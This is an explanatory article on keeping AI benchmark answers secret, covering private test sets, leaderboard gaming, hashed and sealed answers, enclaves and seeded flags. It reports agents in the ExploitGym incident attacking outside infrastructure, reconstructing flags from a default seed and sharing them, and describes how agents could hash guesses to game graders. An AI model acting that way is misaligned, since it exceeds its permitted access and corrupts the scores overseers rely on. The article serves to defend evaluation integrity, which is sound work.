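Anthropic now asks outside evaluators of its less restricted models to block network access by default and to check that it is blocked before every evaluation. It also asks them to have the model try to escape its sandbox under close supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox, and to confirm that each task has a solution. It wants prompts to state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a claim that there is no internet may be false.

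Instructions and monitoring can reduce the number of attempts to break out of isolation. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, agents' tendency to attack outside infrastructure during ExploitGym fell by more than 99% when they ran with the instructions and software that customers use. But an evaluator who wants to measure a model's maximum capability may not want those restraints, and then has to rely more on isolation.

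Benchmarks of web research have to give the agent internet access. Evaluators can still keep the grader and its copy of the answers on another machine, which protects the scoring from tampering but doesn't stop the agent from finding copies of the answers online.

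## Private held-out test sets

A held-out set consists of test items that the evaluator withholds from the public and from the developers of the models tested. This makes copies of the answers less likely to appear online. But to use the set, the evaluator has to show the questions to a model and tell somebody the score, and both steps reveal some information about the test.

### Who sees the questions

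Suppose the person who wrote the Tidewater task writes a new one and keeps it private. If a model's weights are available to download, the writer can run the model on a machine with no network connection, and nobody else sees the task. But most leading commercial models run only on their developers' servers. To test one of those, the writer has to send the developer the code and the bug report, and can't stop the developer from storing them. The writer doesn't have to send the expected value, but a developer that has the question can pay an engineer to answer it.

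| Arrangement | Who sees the questions | Who sees the answers | What the participant gets back |
|---|---|---|---|
| The keeper queries a model on its developer's servers | Keeper and developer | Keeper | A score, usually public |
| A team hands in a program and the keeper runs it offline | Keeper | Keeper | A score |
| The keeper publishes the questions and collects answers | Everyone | Keeper | A score for each set of answers |

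The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, uses the first two arrangements. It runs ARC-AGI, a series of benchmarks made of puzzles and small games whose rules the test-taker has to work out. It tests commercial models on a "semi-private" set of tasks, which the developers' servers receive during the test. ARC Prize requires these developers to agree to retain no data. It also keeps web search off, because a search could carry part of a task onto the web, but it acknowledges that some leakage is possible over time. It uses a second, fully private set for contest entries that run without outside servers. ARC Prize's paper *ARC-AGI-2* puts the probability of leakage from this use near zero.

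An agreement to retain nothing is a contract, and the keeper has no technical means of enforcing it. The risk also grows with the number of companies tested. Between 9 June and 20 November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed 38 entries for models from 14 companies. If each company had a one-in-100 chance of leaking the tasks, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak would be

1 − 0.99^14 ≈ 13%.

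An organization that insists on a no-retention contract before running its private test may be unable to test some models. In June 2026 Anthropic required every user of Claude Fable 5 to let the company keep prompts and outputs for 30 days. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on those terms, and some other evaluators also withheld their private prompts. ARC Prize now lists scores for that model on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 but none on ARC-AGI-3.

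### Private answers and unlisted ones

Withholding a test set doesn't always control access to it, because its security may still depend on nobody knowing where the tasks came from.

SWE-Bench Pro has three parts, which Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, describe:

- 731 public tasks from 11 open-source projects;
- 858 held-out tasks from 12 other open-source projects;
- 276 commercial tasks from 18 private codebases that Scale AI bought from startups.

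Anyone can download the code used for the held-out tasks, along with the changes that solved them, but Scale AI keeps secret which changes it turned into tasks. This makes it harder for a developer to train on the test. It does much less to stop an agent with open network access, which receives the task and can then look up the fix, just as it could for Tidewater. Deng and colleagues also chose projects with copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its code, in the hope that companies would avoid training on them. The commercial code isn't on the public web, so neither training data nor search results should contain the answers.

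Humanity's Last Exam also has a private set for checking whether models have overfitted to the public questions. It can help expose an inflated score, but it can't prevent scores on the public questions from being inflated. Companies normally report those scores, and Han and colleagues found copies of the public questions on Hugging Face.

Another approach is to ask questions whose answers nobody has already written down. *VEX-BENCH* (Shi, Tsien and colleagues, 2026) does this for a routine software security task. An agent receives a software project and the identifier of a known flaw in a package the project depends on. It must decide whether the flaw actually affects the project and, if not, choose one of four reasons. The agent may search the web, as a human analyst would, and will find descriptions of the flaw. It won't find the verdict, because five annotators with security experience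 produced the verdicts for the benchmark, spending about half an hour on each case.

Shi and colleagues checked whether the answers had leaked some other way. The 75 cases came from public requests to change a project's code. Only three of those requests discussed whether the flaw was exploitable, and none gave the annotators' verdict. The researchers also gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 the openings of 19 requests and asked them to write the rest. Only one of the 38 completions matched the original, because that request repeated its own title. The agents worked in containers without the labels or the projects' git history. In these tests, even full knowledge of how the benchmark worked would not have helped an agent find an answer.

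That protection ends with publication. The paper links to the benchmark's code and data, and lists the labels among the contents of the release. Anyone who repeats the experiment with web access therefore has to block the copies or check the logs, as with any public benchmark. The labels are also easy to guess. An agent that always answers "not affected" gets 70.7% accuracy without reading any code. Shi and colleagues also ask for the reason behind each verdict, and report measures that penalise this kind of guessing.

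### What a gap between public and private scores can show

If a model does much better on public questions than on private ones, it may have memorised the public ones, but the comparison works only if the two sets are equally hard. Scale AI built GSM1k, a fresh set of school mathematics problems, partly to show that some well-known models had overfitted to the public benchmark GSM8k (*Private Benchmarks for Fairer Tests*, The Batch).

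ARC Prize allows for differences in difficulty between its test sets. Before it verifies an outside team's result, the public and semi-private scores must agree within 10 percentage points for ARC-AGI-1, 15 for ARC-AGI-3 and 3 for ARC-AGI-2, whose sets it calibrated to be equally hard for people. For ARC-AGI-3, it is unclear which set is harder. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the benchmark, describes the public games as easier than the private ones, while the foundation's current testing policy describes them as harder than the semi-private ones. Until this is settled, a ten-point gap on that benchmark can't count as evidence of memorisation.

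ARC Prize also watches for a narrowing gap between public and semi-private scores, which could mean the semi-private tasks are becoming as exposed as the public ones. But the gap also narrows when both scores approach 100%, and several models now score 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1.

On SWE-Bench Pro, the usual comparison is between the public and commercial parts. The figures for the first two models below come from the benchmark's own page, Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*. The other figures are second-hand. Those for the two Claude models come from Wombatech's *SWE-bench Pro*, and those for Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 come from Morph's *SWE-bench Pro*.

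| Model | Public tasks | Commercial tasks | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 17.8% | 4.9 |
| GPT-5 | 23.1% | 14.9% | 8.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.9% | 23.4% | 22.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.9% | 47.1% | 4.8 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 61.5% | 51.5% | 10.0 |

Every model does worse on the commercial code. Memorisation could explain this, but so could the startups' code being harder to work with. With only 276 commercial tasks, chance alone can produce a gap of five or six points, so the results for Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.6 are compatible with no real difference.

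The gap between public and commercial scores also depends on the test settings. GPT-5's public score on Scale's current leaderboard is 41.8%, apparently because Scale later allowed models more turns and more spending. Compared with the 15.7% that Deng and colleagues report for GPT-5 on the commercial tasks, that is a gap of 26 points instead of 8. The 858 held-out tasks would better show how much of the gap is contamination, because Scale chose them to mirror the public ones, but Scale Labs says it will not publish those results on its leaderboards.

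### Training for a test that nobody has leaked

A developer can also prepare a model for private questions without seeing them. If the public and private tasks are similar, the developer can have a model write and solve new tasks in the same style, check the solutions with a program, and train on the reasoning that succeeded. The ARC-AGI-3 paper argues that this has happened, deliberately or not, with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. It cites the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on an ARC task, where colours are represented as numbers. The model correctly interpreted 3 as green and 6 as magenta, although the prompt hadn't mentioned ARC or explained the code. This shows that the model had learned the format well, but not how much that raised its score.

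In response, ARC Prize deliberately made most of ARC-AGI-3's private games unlike the public ones. It published 25 games and withheld 110, split equally between the semi-private and fully private sets. Its official leaderboard never includes scores on the public games. To show why, ARC Prize released a program that scores 100% on those games by replaying human moves.

These precautions didn't keep the benchmark hard for long. In March 2026 the best leading model scored 0.5% on the semi-private games. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, GPT-6 Astra 99.95% in early September and GPT-6.2 100% in November. Nothing in those results points to a leak. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* suggests Anthropic may have trained for the skills and puzzle formats, since Opus 5 was the company's first model developed after the format became public. On Witness, a private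 benchmark of interactive puzzles by another author, Opus 5 only tied with Fable 5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.

Keeping the games secret also doesn't settle what the score measures. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the same model played the same semi-private games with two harnesses. It scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9% when OpenAI's software preserved its reasoning between moves. As far as anyone knows, no answers leaked in either case, but readers still have to decide which score describes the model.

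### What a score gives away

Now take a set that has never leaked, consisting of 500 yes-or-no questions. A participant who has read none of them submits random answers. The expected score is 50%, and the standard deviation is

0.5/√500 ≈ 2.2 percentage points.

Suppose the participant submits *k* = 1,000 random sets of answers and reports the best. With *n* questions, the best score is expected to be at most about

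½ + √(ln k / 2n) = 0.5 + √(6.91/1,000) ≈ 58%.

The participant has gained up to eight points by guessing often. The gain grows slowly with the number of guesses, *k*, because it depends on the logarithm of *k*, and it shrinks as the test gets longer. With 5,000 questions it would be under three points.

Combining the guesses is far more effective. Each score reveals whether a set of random answers was right more often than wrong. The participant reverses every set that scored below 50%, turning each yes into a no, and then takes a majority vote of all 1,000 sets on each question. After the reversals, a typical set is right on only 51.8% of the questions. But the sets err independently, so the vote is right much more often, on an expected share of about

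Φ(√(2k/πn)) = Φ(1.13) ≈ 87%,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. One more submission then earns 87% on questions that the participant has never read. The keeper guarded the file perfectly and gave most of the answers away in the scores.

Real participants rarely guess at random, but keeping only the changes that raise a score is a milder version of the same thing. An agent can do this too if the harness lets it submit repeatedly and shows it a score each time.

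### Two ways to say less

Organisers of machine-learning contests have long limited the number of submissions and rounded the scores. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, called such measures "poorly understood heuristics" and proposed a rule with a mathematical guarantee. For each participant, the leaderboard shows only the best score so far. When a new submission arrives:

1. The keeper scores it privately.
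2. If it beats the displayed score by more than a fixed margin, the keeper displays the new score, rounded to a multiple of the margin.
3. Otherwise the display stays as it was, and the participant learns only that the submission wasn't a clear improvement.

If the margin is five points and the 500-question leaderboard starts at 50%, about 11 in 1,000 random submissions would score above 55%. The first of these would most likely raise the displayed score to 55%. Another random submission would then have to score above 60% to change it, and the chance of that happening even once in 1,000 tries is about 0.3%. The majority vote also fails, because the participant no longer learns which submissions were slightly better than chance. The drawback is that an honest team whose system has improved by three points also sees no change.

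The guarantee requires a large test set. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) concludes that something like the Ladder is unavoidable and that keeping the error within ε requires on the order of M/ε³ test items, where M is the number of accounts a participant holds. Leaving out constants and logarithms, an error of five points requires 8,000 items for one account, and a participant with eight accounts can double the error on a test of that size. Few agent benchmarks have even 1,000 tasks. These figures describe the worst case, though, and Blum and Hardt found that the Ladder worked well on real submissions from a contest on the competition platform Kaggle.

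Dwork and colleagues' reusable holdout, also from 2015, suits a keeper who has both a public and a private set. The keeper scores each system on both. If the scores differ by less than a threshold, the keeper returns the public score, which the participant could have calculated anyway. Otherwise, the keeper returns the private score with a little random noise. After a fixed number of these noisy answers, the keeper stops answering altogether. Participants can submit many systems, as long as few of them overfit the public set. For benchmarks, the two sets again have to be equally hard, or systems that have not overfitted could use up the limit.

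ARC Prize's 2025 contest protected its prizes more simply, by basing them on 120 tasks whose scores teams saw only after sharing their solutions. During the contest, the public standings showed scores on 120 other, semi-private tasks. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1,455 teams submitted 15,154 entries, about ten each. A team could inflate its public score for months by tuning entries to the standings, but it got no feedback from the tasks that decided the prizes.

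### Choosing which score to publish

Repeated testing can mislead the public even if the participant learns nothing useful from it. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that on Chatbot Arena, a popular chatbot leaderboard, a few companies could privately test several variants of a model before release and retract scores they didn't like. Meta privately tested 27 variants before it released Llama 4.

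The best of 27 scores partly reflects luck. If the variants were equally good and their errors independent, the highest score would on average be about two standard errors above the true one. On a benchmark with 731 tasks and a true success rate of 50%, that is 3.7 percentage points. Real variants tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, which makes the effect smaller. Chatbot Arena also gave companies data they could learn from, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that even limited extra data could raise performance on a related test by up to 112% in relative terms.

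The Ladder would hide small, lucky improvements, but only if the keeper treats all 27 variants as one participant's submissions. The keeper could address the problem more directly by publishing every result, or at least the number of attempts. ARC Prize says that sponsors can't have results withheld or delayed. When it tests a model before public release, it publishes the result within 30 days of that release, but this rule sets no deadline for variants that the developer never releases.

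### Who checks the keeper

A private test set requires people to trust its keeper instead of the participants, and the keeper may have reasons to favour one of them. The best-known dispute is over FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3 had solved about 25% of them, far more than any earlier model. The public then learned that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. Epoch AI said that OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions, except for a held-out portion, and had agreed verbally not to train on them. It also acknowledged that it should have been more open with the mathematicians who wrote the problems.

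Nobody showed that OpenAI had trained on the problems. Epoch AI later tested the released version of o3, which scored about 10%, but both the model and the selection of problems had changed, so the drop from the earlier score isn't evidence of misuse. Still, outsiders had no way to tell whether OpenAI had trained on the problems. FrontierMath was private to them, but OpenAI, whose models it ranked, could read most of the answers.

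Keeping a test set private also makes its errors harder for outsiders to find. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 of them, and five software engineers then reviewed the instruction, tests and reference patch for each flagged task. They judged 249 tasks broken, about a third of the public set. Some tests required details missing from the instruction, while others passed incomplete work. OpenAI withdrew its earlier recommendation of the benchmark. It could carry out this audit because the tasks were public. Outsiders have no comparable way to check whether a similar share of the private commercial tasks is broken.

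Even careful reference answers can be wrong or incomplete. Shi and colleagues looked at five cases in which GPT-5.5 and the annotators gave different reasons why a flaw did no harm. In four, the evidence supported both reasons. If the test set had stayed secret, those four would still have counted as errors by the model.

One response to these problems is to have an organization with less at stake keep the test. ARC Prize names its donors, gives sponsors no privileged access to private tasks, and requires staff with an interest in a company to withdraw from decisions about it. Three outside academics review its methods but don't check individual results. This is better than having a developer guard the test for its own model, but the public still has to take each private score on trust.

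A benchmark's maintainers can also replace the questions regularly. ARC Prize releases a new version of its benchmark roughly every year, partly because each round of testing exposes the old tasks a little more. A year was too long for ARC-AGI-3, since the best models had solved almost all of it after six months. To keep new scores comparable with old ones, maintainers have to test some models on both versions or measure how hard each version is for human volunteers.

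Delayed release is most useful for correcting mistakes. The keeper uses a set of questions for a fixed period, retires it, and then publishes the questions, the answers and the models' responses. Outsiders can then find wrong answers and recalculate the old scores. They can also check that nobody has changed the answers, if the keeper published a commitment to them beforehand. But the correction might come a year after companies have chosen products based on the wrong scores, and every retired set gives developers more material for learning the style of the next one.

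## Hashed and sealed answers

Publishing a benchmark's answers lets anyone grade a run, but it also lets anyone copy them, while withholding them means the public has to take every score on trust. Websites faced a similar problem with passwords. A site has to check the password a user types, but if it stores readable passwords, a thief who breaks in gets them all. Well-run sites therefore store only a hash, or fingerprint, of each password, and a benchmark can likewise publish hashes of its answers.

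### Checking an answer against its fingerprint

A cryptographic hash function turns any text into a fixed-length value called a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 256 bits whether the input is one letter or a novel. The same input always gives the same hash, but changing a single character gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover a text from its SHA-256 hash, or to find two texts with the same hash.

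For a question *q* with the answer *a*, the benchmark's author publishes the question and

h = H(q ‖ a),

where H is the hash function and ‖ joins the two texts. To grade a response *a′*, anyone can calculate H(q ‖ a′) and see whether it equals *h*.

The question serves here as a salt, which is extra text that makes identical answers hash differently and doesn't need to be secret. Without it, every "B" in a multiple-choice test would have the same hash, so a cheat could hash the letters A to D once and read off the whole answer key, instead of having to hash them again for each question.

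A salt does not slow down guesses at a single answer. To do that, the author can use a deliberately slow hash function such as Argon2, which repeats its work many times and fills a set amount of memory. The delay is barely noticeable when checking one answer but adds up over a million guesses. The memory requirement also makes it harder to run many guesses at once on specialised chips.

Hashing removes the weakness in BrowseComp, whose public key decrypts its answers, because a hash has no key for an agent to find.

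### A public test of dangerous knowledge

Bricman (2023), in *Hashmarks*, proposed hashed answers for tests of sensitive knowledge, such as knowledge useful for bioterrorism. An ordinary answer key on that subject would be a handbook. His procedure has four steps:

1. Each expert writes questions, hashes the answers with the questions as salt, and sends both to an auditor.
2. The auditor sends the questions to the other experts, who answer those they can and return their answers as hashes.
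3. The auditor drops any question that too few experts answered or on which the hashes disagree.
4. The auditor publishes the remaining questions in plain text, with the hashes of their answers.

The auditor can check that experts agree by comparing hashes, without reading their answers. But this comparison can't distinguish a wrong answer from a different spelling. If one expert wrote 06:12 and another wrote 6:12, the auditor would see two unrelated hashes and throw out a good question. Grading has the same problem, so Bricman asks for answers that are "obscure, yet unambiguous", such as the standard name of a chemical.

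Few agent benchmarks have answers like that. A software fix or an essay has no single correct wording, and a model that judges free text usually has to read the reference answer. *QuArch* (2025), a benchmark on computer architecture, stores its reference answers in encrypted files, which its software decrypts only in memory. The grading machine then needs the key, and the evaluator must keep the agent away from that machine.

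Hashes also hide the author's mistakes from outsiders, as a private test set does. An outsider might suspect a mistake if several strong models gave the same rejected answer, but couldn't look up the author's answer.

### Guessing short answers

Most benchmark answers are too easy to guess for hashing to protect them well. A cheat can hash one guess after another until a hash matches. The table shows the longest this search can take on one processor core, at one second per guess and at one minute per guess. One minute is roughly how long each guess takes on a consumer machine with Bricman's suggested settings.

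| Answer | Possibilities | At one second each | At one minute each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of four choices | 4 | 4 seconds | 4 minutes |
| A time of day, to the minute | 1,440 | 24 minutes | 24 hours |
| A whole number below one million | 1,000,000 | about 12 days | about 1.9 years |
| A random 128-bit string | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 10³¹ years | about 6 × 10³² years |

Slowing a computer from a million guesses a second to one a minute adds about 26 bits of security. A whole number below one million has 20 bits, so the total is 46, far short of the 128 bits of a modern key. The cheat can also spread the work over many machines, and 1,000 cores each making one guess a minute would try every number below one million in about 17 hours. If a core rents for five cents an hour, that search costs at most about $830, and trying every possible time for the Tidewater task costs $1.20. The delay also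 slows honest graders, since one core would take more than eight hours to hash 500 responses.

These figures assume a blind search, but a language model can try its most likely answers first. Bricman calls this "likelihood prioritization" and says that only the salt and the slow hash hinder it. An agent that has read the Tidewater bug report would first try 06:12, the correct answer.

During the test, an agent with a command line that is unsure which of five answers is right can hash all five and submit the one that matches. Its score then shows how often its guesses included the right answer, which is easier than choosing it. Bricman replies that a model whose early guesses include the answer already has some of the knowledge. That is a fair reply when the evaluator wants to know what a determined user could get from a model, since such a user can also try several answers. It is less persuasive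 for a benchmark that ranks models on the answers they settle on.

Bricman also argues that developers would struggle to train a model on the hashes, because each check is slow and a response is either completely right or completely wrong. But once a guess matches, a developer can store the answer and compare later responses with it instantly. All-or-nothing marking doesn't prevent training either. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) point out in *First Proof* that FrontierMath's exact final answers make it suitable for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for correct responses.

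### Hashing a whole paper at once

An author can make guessing much harder by hashing many answers together. One hundred four-choice answers allow

4¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1.6 × 10⁶⁰

combinations, more than a 128-bit key. But a single hash can confirm only a perfect paper. A response with 99 correct answers fails to match, just like one with none.

A grader could recover some near misses by trying small changes to the answer sheet. If it has one mistake, there are 100 × 3 = 300 possible changes to try, which take five minutes at one second each. Two mistakes require up to 44,550 more tries, or about 12 hours, and three require about 4.4 million, or 50 days. A cheat can run the same search, so the joint hash protects the answers badly against a model that already gets nearly everything right, though it works well against a weak one.

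Smaller groups give a partial score at the cost of security. Ten four-choice answers allow 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations, so a search again takes up to 12 days at one second each. And if a model answers each question correctly 90% of the time, independently, it completes only

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%

of the groups. The score is still usable, but it exaggerates differences between good models and gives no credit for most of what weaker ones know.

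Bricman considered revealing only the number of correct answers, but a cheater could work out the answers by changing one response at a time and watching the total, as with a leaderboard score.

Bricman acknowledges that even hashes nobody can guess would leave other problems. Developers grade their own models, so they can claim a perfect score or hide a good one, and a model can withhold what it knows. Public questions about dangerous subjects can also draw attention to those subjects. He suggests mixing in less sensitive questions as false leads, but this weakens the measurement. If a tenth of the questions concern serious dangers, a model could score 90% while getting all of those questions wrong.

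### Sealing the answers until after the test

An author who doesn't need outsiders to grade immediately can avoid the guessing problem with a commitment. The author picks a long random value *r*, keeps it secret, and publishes

c = H(r ‖ a)

before the test. Afterwards the author publishes *r* and *a*, and anyone can repeat the calculation and confirm that it gives *c*. Until then, a cheat who suspects that the answer is 06:12 can't check the guess without also guessing *r*. If *r* has 128 bits, even a yes-or-no answer is safe from guessing.

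With a commitment, only the author can grade a response before revealing *r*. Hashed answers use nearly the same formula, but their salt must be public so that everyone can check a response, and the public salt also lets people guess the answer.

An author can also publish an encrypted file and release its key later. This is slightly less binding than a hash commitment, because with some common ciphers a dishonest author can prepare a file that decrypts to different texts under different keys. Publishing a hash commitment to the text as well prevents this.

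First Proof, a mathematics test that eleven researchers set in February 2026, kept its answers in encrypted files. Its ten questions came from the mathematicians' own research. They had solved each one in a proof of about five pages or less but had not published the solutions. Abouzaid and colleagues encrypted the solutions on 5 February and published the questions for anyone to try, with any AI system and full use of the internet. According to Scientific American's *Mathematicians issue a major challenge to AI*, the solutions were to be decrypted just before midnight on 13 February. The First Proof paper later reprinted them and described them as identical to the ones encrypted on 5 February.

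Sealing suited these questions much better than hashing would have. A theorem can have several valid proofs, so graders couldn't check an attempt by comparing hashes, and experts had to read each one. The solutions also only had to stay hidden for about a week.

### What the seal proves

If the sealed file contains the published solutions when opened, the authors didn't change them after seeing the AI systems' attempts. An outsider can rely on this only with a copy of the original file or a hash of it that someone independent recorded, because an author who controls the website hosting the file could replace it. The seal doesn't prove that the solutions are correct, because an author can seal a wrong answer.

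Nor does it prove that nobody had the answers early. The first version of the First Proof paper stated that the answers had never appeared on the internet, but earlier material turned up for three of the ten questions:

- For question 1, Martin Hairer's homepage had once carried a short sketch of the proof. In the organisers' trials, an OpenAI model cited the note and wrongly treated it as a detailed proof.
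- Question 9 was a variant of a theorem that Joe Kileel, its author, had published with others in 2024. Scientific American reported that a nearly identical proof already existed.
- For question 10, Tammy Kolda found the main idea of an AI solution in an older paper. The solution was correct and more efficient than her own, but lacked adequate citations.

Questions 9 and 10 were also the only two that the AI systems answered correctly in the organisers' trials. This doesn't prove that the systems copied, and the sketch for question 1 didn't lead them to a proof. But the encryption couldn't hide any of this material, because it was available before the authors sealed their files.

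The organisers could also have leaked the questions during their trials, when they sent them, without the solutions, to Google and OpenAI models. They opted out of having their data used for training, but as they read the terms, Google still kept the conversations for three days and OpenAI for 30 days. The companies could therefore have had the questions before the public did, though nobody has suggested that either company used them.

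The seal also covers only the organisers' work. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) states that the company posted its attempts at midnight Pacific time at the start of 14 February, about when the solutions were opened. That timing alone can't show that the attempts came first. A participant can show this by publishing a hash of its work before the deadline.

Even that wouldn't show how the participant produced the work. OpenAI thought at least five of its ten attempts were probably correct. But its staff had suggested that the model retry promising strategies, asked it to expand some proofs after experts commented, and picked the best of several attempts for some problems. OpenAI described the process as less clean than a properly controlled evaluation.

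For the next round, the organisers kept the questions private and ran every test themselves. They started each of four AI systems on a fresh cloud machine and allowed it 24 hours with no human help (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*). They ran their preliminary trials only on services that promised to retain no data, and dropped two candidate problems after finding in those trials that published results led quickly to a solution. Referees then graded the attempts without knowing which system had written them.

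These measures addressed problems that encryption could not, especially human help and earlier publication. They also made the test more expensive to run and limited who could enter. First Proof (2026) announced that the organisers used a similar arrangement in October, when the best system solved nine of ten new problems. Each batch becomes public after one use, so the mathematicians have to supply new problems every time.

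### Grading inside trusted hardware

Neither hashing nor a commitment hides the questions from the company whose model is answering them. A neutral organisation could run the test itself, which *TRUCE* (2024) calls evaluation by a trusted third party, but both sides would have to trust it with the private questions and the model. *TRUCE* also describes replacing that organisation with a protected part of a computer, called a trusted execution environment or enclave.

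An enclave encrypts its memory so that even the owner of the machine can't read it. Its chip contains secret numbers from the factory, which it uses to sign a hash of the software it has loaded. This signed statement is called an attestation. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, use it as follows:

1. One side starts an enclave with software that both have agreed on.
2. The evaluator and the developer each check the attestation against the hash they expect.
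3. If it matches, the developer sends in the encrypted model and the evaluator sends in the encrypted questions.
4. Each side approves the code that the other has submitted, and the enclave runs it.
5. The agreed results leave the enclave, which then shuts down and destroys its temporary keys.

This would replace a contractual promise not to retain questions with a technical barrier. Trask and colleagues tried it on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with safety prompts that no model had processed. MLCommons, an industry benchmarking group, supplied the prompts. Staff at AVERI, an AI auditing institute, decrypted and judged the model's responses. An earlier trial in 2024, with Anthropic and the UK's AISI, used only the old GPT-2 model and five rows of data.

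The design assumes that the cloud company and the chip maker won't collude, but in the Gemini trial Google owned the model, ran the cloud and verified the attestation. Some of Google's code inside the enclave was proprietary, so the evaluators couldn't inspect all of it, which AVERI knew and accepted. The enclave's operating system was open source, but outsiders couldn't rebuild it and get the same hash. The evaluators therefore had to trust Google in several places where the full design wouldn't require it, although the paper describes its guarantees as cryptographic.

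Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead below 5%, citing NVIDIA, the maker of the graphics processor they used. They found that legal agreements and code review were the main obstacle. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) measured the overhead of running a small Llama model, with eight billion parameters, on an older kind of enclave that can't use a graphics processor.

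| | Enclave | Ordinary processor | Graphics processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Accuracy on a general knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

The enclave cost about 48 times as much as the graphics processor, but most of the difference came from giving up that processor, and the enclave itself roughly doubled the cost. Limited memory also forced Schnabl and colleagues to compress the model, which probably explains much of its lower accuracy and means they didn't test quite the model a developer would sell. They expect an enclave with a graphics processor could reduce the overhead to about five times.

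Users of an enclave also have to trust the chip's maker, and researchers have found several ways to attack such hardware. Schnabl and colleagues note that if the same test runs on enclaves from different makers, each person can choose which attestation to believe, but one broken enclave is enough to leak the questions or the model.

An enclave keeps outsiders out, but it does not by itself separate an agent from a grader when both run inside it, so the evaluator still needs a sandbox there. Enclaves suit web-research benchmarks even less, because the agent's searches would send parts of the questions outside.

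### Computing on encrypted data

Some cryptographic methods would remove the need to trust a chip maker. Homomorphic encryption would let a developer run its model on questions that stay encrypted, and only the evaluator could decrypt the responses. A zero-knowledge proof would let a developer prove that a particular model earned a particular score without revealing the model. Bricman suggested such proofs as a future remedy for false claims about hashed benchmarks.

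The main objection is still that the proofs are slow. Schnabl and colleagues describe zero-knowledge proofs of a model's output as orders of magnitude slower than their own method, which itself produced fewer than two tokens a second. That would be far too slow for an agent that works for hours and writes millions of tokens. The proofs also don't hide the questions from a developer who runs the model, since the developer has to supply them as input. And a valid proof would confirm a model's score whether the model had memorised the answers or worked them out.

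## Answers generated at test time

Hashes, seals and enclaves protect an answer that existed before the test began. An evaluator can instead design a test whose answer does not exist until the agent starts work, or even until it has finished. Three such designs are called "dynamic", and they differ in what must stay secret and where it is kept.

| What is new | What is still secret | Where the secret sits |
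|---|---|---|
| A program generates a task or an answer from a seed | The seed | On the machine that sets up the run |
| The grader calculates the answer during scoring | The answer, and the program that calculates it | In the grader's memory and files |
| The answer depends on a future event | Nothing that anyone holds yet | Nowhere |

### ExploitGym's flags

A seed is the value from which a program produces random-looking numbers or text. The same program with the same seed always gives the same output, so an evaluator can repeat a run exactly. ExploitGym, the hacking benchmark that OpenAI was running during the July 2026 incident, generates its flags from a seed.

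*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) describes 898 tasks built from real bugs. Of these, 520 are in ordinary programs such as FFmpeg, 185 in the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser, and 193 in the Linux kernel. The agent gets the source code, a description of one bug and an input that triggers it. The vulnerable program runs on a separate target, which also holds a "dynamically generated" flag that ordinary users can't read. To get the flag, the agent has to make the target run code with privileges it shouldn't have.

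Such a flag looks like a much better secret than the Tidewater answer, because it can be as long as a cryptographic key and can't be worked out from facts about the world.

OpenAI's agents could calculate the flags. Wijk and colleagues report that within an hour of the message board's creation, one agent suggested how to reconstruct them. Another agent later captured the real flag from its own target and told the others that it matched the one reconstructed using the benchmark's default seed.

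The open-design rule predicts this result, because an opponent who knows the system also knows the program that generates the flags and the settings that come with it. For anyone who knows the program and the task, the flag can't be less predictable than the seed:

uncertainty about the flag ≤ uncertainty about the seed.

A known default seed has only one possible value, so it provides log₂ 1 = 0 bits of protection, however long the flag is. Seeding with the run's start time would be only slightly better. A day has 86,400 seconds, so an agent that knew the date would have at most about 16 bits to guess.

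A new random 128-bit seed for each run would have solved the problem. Even agents that knew the whole formula would have had almost no chance of calculating a flag. The seed would be a key in Kerckhoffs's sense, since the evaluator could replace it at will. Runs with different seeds would still be comparable, because an exploit is equally hard to write whatever string it retrieves.

The evaluator still has to keep the seed away from the agent. The target needs only the finished flag, so under the principle of least privilege it should not receive the seed. Otherwise, an agent that broke into one target could calculate the flags for all the others. Separate attempts at the same task also need different flags, because agents in the July incident found others working on the same task and could have passed a captured flag along. Once the scores are final, the evaluator can publish the seed so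 that outsiders can check the flags.

The containers in CVE-Bench, the set of tasks about known security flaws, now also generate their secrets at run time, from a configurable seed. Zhu, Kellermann and Kang explain in *CVE-Bench v2.0* that they removed hard-coded secrets in case new models had seen them in training. The change works only if evaluators change the seed, because the same seed produces the same secrets every time. A safer design would have no default seed and would not start without a new one.

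### A correct flag and a valid success

An unpredictable flag proves that the agent reached the protected place, but doesn't show how it got there. ExploitGym therefore also uses an AI agent as a judge, which reads the record of the run and decides whether the exploit used the bug named in the task. The table shows how many flags each model captured within two hours per task, and how many of those runs the judge approved.

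| Model | Flags | Valid successes | Share valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 69% |
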